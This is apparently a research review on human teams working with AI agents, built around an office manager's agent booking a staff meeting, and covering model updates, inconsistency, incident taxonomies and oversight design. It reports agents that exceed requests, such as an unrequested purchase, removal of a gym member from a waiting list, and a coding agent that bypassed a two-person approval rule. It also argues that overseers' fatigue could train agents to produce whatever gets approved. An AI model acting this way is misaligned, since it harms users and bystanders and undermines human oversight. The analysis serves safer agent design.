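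There is some precedent for one person overseeing many machines, since each operator in NASA's simulation monitored 30 aircraft. The same kind of automation handled all 30, so an operator who understood it for one flight could apply that knowledge to the others. Ten agents on different jobs, however, follow ten different plans. If each makes four approval requests, as in the staff meeting, the manager has 40 to read.

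### Three kinds of uncertainty

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, give the fullest argument that such agents strain teaming theory. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty:

- Trajectory uncertainty concerns the course of action. The agent chooses and revises its steps as it works, so nobody can know the whole course until the run ends.
- Epistemic uncertainty concerns the standing of what the agent produces. The manager may not be able to tell whether a statement about a hotel is true, or whether "a good place for the two offices to mix" is a sound judgment.
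- Regime uncertainty concerns the rules that govern the agent from one task to the next. Models, standing instructions, tools and memory all change, so an agent with the same name may make different decisions next month.

Lou and colleagues examine these assumptions through team situation awareness, which extends Endsley's three levels of awareness from one person to a group. To coordinate, team members need awareness that is compatible enough at each level. They achieve this largely through shared mental models, which are similar understandings of the task, the roles, the equipment and what might go wrong. People build these models through training, briefings and joint experience, and can then anticipate one another without much discussion.

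Lou and colleagues think the three levels still describe what a person needs to know, but what there is to know has changed. Perceiving now includes noticing that an early search has limited the plan to the lake. Understanding includes knowing how the agent has divided up the job. Anticipating includes predicting how the agent will weigh competing goals. They use the term "projection congruence" for when the person and agent expect similar futures and give each goal similar weight. The manager and the agent could lack this even if both know that the hotel has only 22 rooms, because the manager would change the dates while the agent would send eight people to an inn. Lou and colleagues want researchers to assess the agent's side at all three levels too, but they leave open how to measure it.

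### When more updating makes things worse

Team situation awareness assumes that repeated contact corrects misunderstandings, because people notice a mismatch, talk about it and adjust. Lou and colleagues argue that with an agent, the same process can make misunderstandings worse.

Suppose the agent misses the aim of mixing the two offices and sends a shortlist of three lake hotels with single cabins. The manager asks for the one with better food, so the agent's next search turns up more places with cabins and good food. Each exchange looks like progress, and neither party returns to the original aim. Meanwhile, the agent may be several steps ahead of what the manager has read, and each step commits them further to the plan. Lou and colleagues also describe "corrective obsolescence", in which a correction that once worked loses its value because the agent's priorities have changed.

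They also warn of "oversight decoupling", in which a person follows the state of the task but not changes in how the agent makes decisions. The manager could approve every hotel on its merits and not notice that the agent has begun to favor low prices over keeping people together.

Their article is a commentary that reports no experiment, and they present much of this as questions for research. Some existing results support parts of it. Laban and colleagues found that models kept relying on an early answer after new information had contradicted it. People also adjust slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people accept or reject scripted AI output in grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants revised their beliefs about the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but at about half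 the rate that probability theory prescribes. Beliefs also carried over between tasks, although the AI's accuracy differed from task to task. Participants who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

Other evidence points the opposite way. The coding agents that Feng, Wu and colleagues tested completed more tasks when a simulated user also reported faults than when the user only added requirements. The two cases may differ because those reports came from checks on working software, while the manager and the agent in the cabin example have only each other's messages to go on. Repeated updating therefore probably corrects errors best when the team can check its beliefs against something outside the conversation.

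### The same request on another day

Johnson and colleagues wanted machines to act regularly enough for others to plan around them. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this regularity by running six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always gave the same results, so any difference between runs came from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools scored 0.87 between runs, but the inputs to those tools scored only 0.69. The input score was 0.52 when the request was deliberately vague.

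A manager could therefore learn that the agent reads the calendars before it proposes anything, but not which dates it will propose. Tasks succeeded more often when the agent used tools in a more consistent order (90.2 percent compared with 61.2 percent), while variation in the inputs made no measurable difference. Many of those variations were harmless, such as a different spelling of a search term, but the inputs for the staff meeting include the booking date and the deposit amount.

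Yagubyan's tasks typically took two or three tool calls, and agents seem to behave less consistently on longer tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, found the most variation on complex tasks that spanned several applications, where small early differences had more chances to grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of software repair and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of the text. Success rates varied between runs even when the model always picked the most likely token.

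Greater ability has not removed the problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. If *p* is the proportion of runs that succeed, their consistency score for a task is

(2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Success in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Scores stayed low for all the models. Over those two years, overall reliability rose moderately on customer-service tasks and barely on open-ended research, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. More encouragingly, recent models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better than before,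 though it did not reliably identify which tasks would fail.

### An update cancels what the manager has learned

Suppose the manager has used the agent for 100 bookings. It got 90 right, and all ten mistakes were in restaurant bookings. The manager has learned to check only the restaurant bookings, and so catches every mistake. Then the vendor updates the model. The agent gets 95 of the next 100 bookings right, but all five mistakes are in train tickets, which the manager doesn't check. The agent's accuracy has risen from 90 to 95 percent, but the team's has fallen from 100 to 95 percent.

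Bansal, Nushi and colleagues described this problem in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), before LLM agents existed. In their example, a doctor learns to trust a system's predictions about elderly patients, and a more accurate version then makes its errors on exactly those patients. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. For the bookings, that is 85 out of 90, or 94 percent. This high score doesn't show that all five new errors are in bookings the manager has stopped checking.

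They tested the idea with a game in which paid players judged whether 150 objects were defective. For each object, players could accept the software's verdict, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed and earn nothing. The software was right 80 percent of the time, and its errors followed a visible pattern, such as misjudging blue squares. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy to 85 percent for some players. Their results improved if the update added no new errors. If it introduced errors of a new kind, they did worse than players whose software had never improved, because they had to learn the pattern again. Players saw the result of every choice immediately, whereas the manager might learn about a wrong ticket only on the day of travel.

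Language models change in similar ways. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of small open models. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 121 and 296, and their successors failed 17 to 40 of those. No single warning sign worked across all the tasks and updates to predict which answers would go wrong. Coding behavior can also change between versions. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) looked at whether Claude models kept the small tests that programmers write inside their code. In Python, Haiku 3 kept all of the tests, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again.

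An update can be hard to tell from ordinary variation. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, and suggests that a silent change to the service was the cause. With only a single pass and a single failure, the difference could equally be due to chance.

The agent can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been left idle for over an hour. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep messages short, which later testing linked to a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. The company at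 first had trouble telling the complaints apart from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. It had explained the lower reasoning setting in the product and added notices about how to change it, but most users kept the new default.

Providers make other changes without notice. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times. None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the company's safety documents. Even when a user chooses a fixed version, the provider can still change the standing instructions, safety filters or tools.

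The manager may be slow to notice a change in the agent. Suppose 18 of the agent's last 20 train bookings were right, so the manager rates it at 90 percent. After an update, five of the next ten are wrong. Pooling all 30 bookings gives 77 percent, but if the manager adjusts only half as much as that figure warrants, the rate Biswas and colleagues measured, the estimate falls only to about 83 percent. Even 77 percent is too high if the new version is right half the time, because a different agent made the first 20 bookings.

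People's general impressions of a model are also a poor guide to how well they perform with it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people used models that the researchers had described accurately, oversold or undersold. Changes in their opinion of the model depended on whether it met their expectations and on their own confidence, not on how well they did the task.

A more systematic check is to keep a set of past requests and run them on each new version. *RADE* (2026) defines drift as the probability that two successive versions respond to the same request with a different type of outcome:

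D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of action version t takes on request x, such as answering, asking a person or acting. If the old version asked first on 6 of 50 saved requests where the new one buys tickets, and nothing else changes, D is 12 percent. D doesn't detect a ticket bought for the wrong date if both versions buy one, so someone also has to check the content. The old version should also run twice on the same requests, because some of the 12 percent may be the usual variation between runs.

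### How many of the failures are new

Human teammates are open-ended too. A human assistant might also put eight people in an inn, give a polished reason for it, and come back from a training course with different habits. Lou and colleagues reply that shared norms and accountability limit what a colleague does, and that people negotiate their roles through social cues. But organizations also work with people they hardly know. Airline crews do this by following standard procedures, which suggests treating an updated agent as a new crew member rather than a familiar one who has improved. Klein and colleagues foresaw some of this difficulty when they warned against machines that adapt until the operator can no longer predict what they will do.

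Wang and colleagues' taxonomy can help check how much is new. They read reports of 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, counting some under several. They coded an incident as high autonomy if the agent took the lead and people only delegated, approved or observed. The last column of the table adds the nearest idea in the older research.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | At high autonomy | Nearest older idea |
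|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | Observability, automation surprise |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 36 | Directability |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 | Complacency |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 54 | Late takeover, as with ice on a wing |
| Intervention or handoff fails | 42 | 17 | Trouble taking over from automation |
| Agent exceeds the request | 261 | 91 | Partly, over-trust |
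| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | Partly, repair in conversation |
| Authority outlasts its purpose | 44 | 28 | Partly, working agreements |
| Behavior drifts over time | 56 | 13 | Partly, warnings about adaptation |
| Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 5 | Partly, loss of manual skill |
| Unclear source of information | 224 | 40 | None close |
| Unclear role of the agent | 88 | 25 | None close |

By this count, five of the 12 are familiar, five are partly familiar and two have no close counterpart. Someone else might classify a row or two differently, but a human factors researcher in 2004 would have recognized most of the list. Wang and colleagues make several of these connections themselves. They mention a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged on his fatal trip. His case is an example of the out-of-the-loop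 problem.

Some agent failures partly resemble those of older automation, but open-ended action adds new problems. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Older automation could also act against its operator's wishes, but it couldn't turn a question about prices into a purchase. The gym agent also affected a member who had no dealings with it.

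Wang and colleagues found all 12 kinds of failure both in low-autonomy AI systems, such as chatbots and others under close supervision, and in more independent agents. They did not compare agents with autopilots. They derived the 12 categories from 695 incidents, 453 of which involved low-autonomy systems, and they acknowledge that a collection weighted toward independent agents might have produced different categories. Reducing autonomy could still make some kinds of failure rarer or milder, but these counts of publicized incidents can't establish whether it does.

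### Which ideas transfer

| Idea | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directability | Transfers | People still need to stop and redirect the machine, as the deleted inbox made clear |
| Observability of actions | Transfers | A harness can record tool calls whatever the model writes about them |
| Grounding | Transfers | A request in ordinary language leaves as much unsaid as a conversation does |
| Findings on complacency | Transfer | They concern human attention, which a better model does not change |
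| Predictability | Needs changing | Exact steps vary, but enforced limits and the usual order of work are steadier |
| Shared mental models | Need changing | Experience with one version may mislead people about the next |
| Transparency about reasons | Needs changing | The model's account may omit what influenced it, so people need evidence to compare with it |
| Levels of autonomy | Need changing | One agent can be at several levels, so the level belongs to the action |
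| Working agreements | Need changing | Permissions can outlast the job, so they need an end date and software to enforce them |
| A complete task model prepared in advance | Fails | Nobody can list every step that an unfamiliar website might require |
| Checking less as familiarity grows | Fails | An update can cancel the experience without notice |
| Knowing one machine as a guide to the rest | Fails | Agents on different jobs follow different plans |

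The failures in the last three rows depend more on how broad the job is and how often the agent changes than on its use of a language model. If the manager's agent only bought train tickets from one company and had a fixed model, fixed instructions and a short list of tools, somebody could write out the whole task in advance. The manager could also learn where the agent goes wrong and rely on that knowledge until the next update.

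## Using teaming research deliberately in a new agent design

Designers of an agent as open-ended as the office manager's can still start from teaming research instead of arriving at its ideas by chance. Several works from 2025 and 2026 try to help them do this. The reference lists of these works show what they took from the older literature, but there is much less evidence that their advice improves anyone's work.

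### Guidelines for four parties

*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) began with a workshop of 15 experts on human-AI teaming. The experts watched a video of OpenAI's Operator and imagined building a version better at teamwork. They worked from two older sets of guidelines, by Amershi's group and by Cila, and found that both focused much more on the AI than on the people working with it. They also thought people and agents were too different for advice addressed to the team as a whole.

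The researchers then searched for studies of people working with language models. They looked beyond agents because there were few studies of systems like Operator, which had appeared only in January 2025. They collected 481 recommendations, many of them overlapping, from 93 empirical papers and combined them with the workshop's ideas into 27 draft guidelines.

The guidelines are arranged by stage of teamwork, as in research on human teams. In the early stages, the team is set up and its members learn about one another. During active collaboration, the team alternates between planning or evaluating the work and doing it. The completion stage ends one round of work. Two more groups of guidelines, one on continuous learning and one on emotions and relationships, apply throughout. Each guideline also addresses one or more of four parties: the agent, its user, the team's designer and the organization.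 The table takes one guideline for each of these parties and applies it to the staff meeting.

| Stage | Addressed to | Guideline | In the staff meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stages | Team designer | Build the agent from separate parts | The company can switch off train booking if a colleague takes over the travel |
| Active collaboration | User | Use prompts to verify the output | The manager asks for every cost in the plan, with the supplier's own email beside it |
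| Active collaboration | Agent | Keep messages direct and about actions | "Approve the $4,500 deposit by 5 p.m., or the room hold lapses" |
| Continuous learning | Organization | Audit the team periodically | Twice a year, someone else compares a sample of approvals with what the company paid |

A developer can put the agent's guidelines into its training or its standing instructions. Yurrita and colleagues assume the model can follow them. The deleted inbox gives reason to doubt this, so the developer shouldn't rely on these guidelines alone to prevent a serious mistake.

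Ten more experts tested the draft, five in a survey and five in interviews. Each read about something going wrong with a health, coding, legal or travel assistant, then used the guidelines to think of ways to prevent it. The researchers discarded one survey response because its quality dropped partway through. They merged three pairs of overlapping guidelines, which left 24.

The experts generally found the guidelines relevant to the coding and legal assistants, but had more doubts about the other two. One asked about the travel assistant, "Who is the team here?" They saw helping a traveler as a single encounter, while the guidelines assume a team that keeps working together. The staff meeting falls between these cases, since it is office work but may happen only once a year.

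The experts worried that step-by-step explanations would make people rely too much on an agent, so the advice to provide explanations for checking output was usefully changed to advice to provide information. However, all 25 experts worked at academic institutions, and they judged the guidelines by imagining their effects. No team used the guidelines, so nobody knows whether they improve performance.

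### Before the first task and after the last

Eight of the 24 guidelines concern the early stages, which researchers have mostly neglected. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants, published from 2007 to 2024, and divided a team's life into four phases. Most of the studies cover the two middle phases, in which members take on roles and learn to coordinate. Few examine team formation, when members agree on their purpose and accept one another, or team improvement, when they learn to handle new situations over a long period.

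The experiments are usually too short for either. Participants often meet the agent through a few lines of instructions. Wang and colleagues give examples of a team that existed for 36 minutes and a discussion that lasted an hour. Researchers often judge a team's prospects by asking people whether they would use the system again, which is a weak substitute for observing whether they do.

For the staff meeting, formation might take ten minutes. The manager explains that the two offices need to mix, the agent says it can email hotels but not phone them, and the 30 staff learn that an agent will write to them. After the meeting, the manager notes that the lake hotel ran short of rooms, corrects the working agreement, and saves a few requests to try on next year's version of the agent.

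The review also recommends giving agents more humanlike social behavior, such as recognizing emotions, so that people see them as collaborators rather than tools. But in one experiment it cites, people were more confident in their creativity when they believed their teammate was a robot, and other studies it cites suggest that humanlike designs raise expectations that the agent then fails to meet. The experts in Yurrita and colleagues' study also questioned whether agents should have emotional intelligence. A designer with limited time can probably leave this out, since a warmer manner wouldn't help the manager notice that the budget excludes travel.

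### Oversight that wears people down

A team that lasts for years has another problem if its human members gradually become worse at checking the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this is what current designs encourage, or in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four steps:

1. Checking an agent takes attention, knowledge of the job and a grasp of what the agent has done so far.
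2. People keep up their knowledge by doing the work, which the agent now does for them.
3. What remains is a stream of mostly routine requests, and people get used to approving them.
4. If developers then use those approvals to train or evaluate agents, the agents may come to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

The second step is Bainbridge's 1983 observation, and experiments on complacency support the third. The fourth is the least certain. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, but they call the feedback loop potential and don't demonstrate it in a working system.

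Their evidence that people lose skills comes partly from other uses of AI, including a study of brain activity during essay writing, and from users' own accounts. The size of the problem must also depend on the job. A programmer who hands over daily work has more practiced skill to lose than someone who arranges one staff meeting a year.

Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to change the interface and organizations to change how people work. The table gives some of their proposals.

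| Proposal | Who introduces it | In the staff meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgment before seeing the agent's | Developer | The manager enters the most they would pay for a venue, then sees the agent's choice |
| Ask a question at the moment of approval | Developer | "What would make this the wrong hotel?" |
| Plant known errors | Developer | A false request asks for a deposit on the wrong dates |
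| Practice without the agent | Organization | The manager arranges every third meeting by hand |
| Separate the roles | Organization | A colleague who doesn't need the booking finished approves large payments |
| Stop rewarding speed | Organization | Nobody counts how quickly managers clear their requests |

Planted errors give the most direct measure of attention, but they suit people who handle many requests. Suppose an employee reviews 400 requests a month, eight of them planted, and catches five of the eight. The catch rate is about 63 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 31 to 86 percent, so it would take several months to tell an alert reviewer from a tired one. A manager who sees four requests per meeting could never provide enough data, and would soon resent the planted ones. The harness must also block a planted payment if somebody approves it.

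Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how people review requests is a form of workplace surveillance. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

A critic could reply that the company should stop depending on human attention where software does better. In Anthropic's test, a separate model stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did, and breaks and training probably wouldn't close that gap. Mitchell and colleagues respond to a related objection, that better tools will solve the problem. They point out that logs and explanations still need an alert reader and that no interface can fix an exhausting shift. That response doesn't apply to a reviewing model, because the model doesn't need rest.

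The reply works well for actions that are dangerous no matter who asks for them. It works less well when the right answer depends on what the user wants, which Anthropic's reviewing model sometimes misjudged. No reviewer can tell from a hotel booking that the manager would rather change the dates than split the group, unless the manager has said so. A sensible design would therefore let software block the dangerous actions and leave a few questions of intent to the manager. Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need human judgment, and their proposals are much more practical when there are four such decisions rather than four hundred.

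### Checking an order before planning

Software can also catch some impossible requests before the agent makes a plan. The Playbook could do something similar, but only for prepared plays. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, let the operator of a vehicle write an order in ordinary language:

1. A language model translates the order into signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that have to hold over time.
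2. A filter splits the translation into separate conditions.
3. For each condition, the filter calculates every starting state from which the vehicle could meet it, given how the vehicle moves and where the obstacles are. If the vehicle's actual state is not among them, the condition is impossible.
4. If all the conditions pass, another program plans the route. If not, the language model explains to the operator which condition failed.

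For example, "reach the goal within 30 seconds and never touch the obstacle" becomes

◇[0,30] goal ∧ □[0,30] ¬obstacle

where ◇ means "at some time in this period", □ means "throughout this period", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

The notation also gives each condition a score, which is positive when the condition is met. For an "at least this much" condition, the score is the actual amount minus the required amount. When conditions are joined by "and", their combined score is the lowest of the individual scores. Suppose a plan for the staff meeting costs $17,600 and uses a hotel with 22 beds. The budget scores 20,000 − 17,600 = 2,400, but the beds score 22 − 30 = −8. The plan as a whole scores −8, so it fails, and the separate scores show that the beds are the reason.

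Choi and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated school bus that had to reach three stops between 8:30 and 9:00. A school zone closed until 9:00 cut off one of the stops. GPT-4o classified the trip as feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 classified it as possibly feasible. The filter correctly rejected all three models' translations. In another test, the researchers altered a small drone's mission so that it had to be in two distant areas at once. The filter identified the faulty condition, and the language model's suggested fix was to visit the areas separately. The tests covered a handful of prepared missions, and the paper reports no trial with human operators.

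The filter checks the translation, which may not match what the operator meant, so a translation that drops part of an instruction can easily pass. The school bus also had to return to its starting point after the pickups. GPT-4o and Claude translated this as a requirement to be at the starting point at some time during the half hour, which is already true before the bus moves. Llama's translation required the bus to visit the stops in a fixed order, which nobody had asked for.

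Splitting an order also loses information. Choi and colleagues note that two conditions can each be possible separately but not together. For example, some hotels may have 30 beds and others may fit the budget, but there may be none that meets both conditions. Splitting can also make an order stricter. At one setting, "don't buy train tickets until the hotel confirms" would become "get the hotel to confirm, and don't buy train tickets at all".

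The calculation in the third step requires equations for how the vehicle moves, and no such equations exist for hotel websites. An agent's designer can still turn part of a request into conditions that software can test. Dates, beds and costs work well as such conditions, and the manager should confirm the translated conditions before relying on them. "Help the two offices mix" would still require judgment.

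### Several people, each with an assistant

All these proposals are harder to apply when several colleagues use separate AI tools on one job. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) observed twelve researchers in three teams. Each team had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper using Claude, ChatGPT and similar tools, while a silent observer recorded what happened to the AI's output.

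The teams produced material faster than they could evaluate it together. Of 33 recorded interactions with AI, the researchers accepted one result and modified five. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27, though they may have missed some or been too busy to write them down. One team stopped using AI to design its experiment about half an hour into the session. Claude gave another team a summary full of unexplained acronyms, which most of the team couldn't follow because the conversation behind it was private.

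Sankaran and Banerjee cite *Ten Challenges* on observability and directability but don't use its list to plan or analyze the sprint, though it would have fitted well. The flood of unread material is a failure to limit the effort of coordination, and the private conversations left people without common ground. Several of Sankaran and Banerjee's seven proposals address the same demands. They include a shared record of each person's work with AI, compulsory points for the team to evaluate output together, and a limit on the amount of unreviewed material.

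For the staff meeting, a colleague in finance might tell a separate agent that the budget has fallen to $18,000 while the manager's agent keeps planning for $20,000. A shared list of limits that both agents read would prevent this. The sprint can't show how much such measures help, since it tested none of them, had no comparison group working without AI, and didn't include any scoring of the teams' papers for quality.

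### What the approaches cost and who uses them

| Work | What it demands | Evidence | Use in products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yurrita and colleagues | Effort from designers, users and management | Ten experts judged the guidelines | None reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Attention to the team before and after the task | 133 studies, few of them on those phases | None reported for its framework |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Slower approvals, training and changes to people's jobs | Research on automation and AI use, but no test of the proposals together | Some parts, such as approval gates |
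| Choi and colleagues | Formal conditions and equations for the vehicle | Simulations and flights by a small drone | None reported |
| Sankaran and Banerjee | Shared records and joint reviews | One 100-minute session without a comparison group | None reported for the full set |

The manager's company could start with two inexpensive measures. The harness could check the budget and the number of beds, and the manager could set a maximum price before seeing the agent's choice. The full set of guidelines makes more sense for a company whose staff work with agents every day.

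At least one AI company gives its customers advice of this kind. Anthropic's *What a strong team looks like*, part of a course on working with agents, recommends clear roles, a written statement of the team's aim, access to the right information, and trust that grows gradually. These recommendations resemble teaming research, though that alone doesn't show where they came from. Anthropic's *Practical ways to get started* suggests a written standard for each task and a weekly review involving both people and agents. It also advises letting an agent do more on one kind of task after it has handled that task well several times in a row.

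The number of successes required matters because an agent that gets 80 percent of bookings right has a 33 percent chance of getting five in a row right, but an 11 percent chance of getting ten. The manager's agreement, which lets the agent buy train tickets alone after ten approvals without a change, is therefore a safer version of the rule. The count should go back to zero whenever the vendor updates the model.
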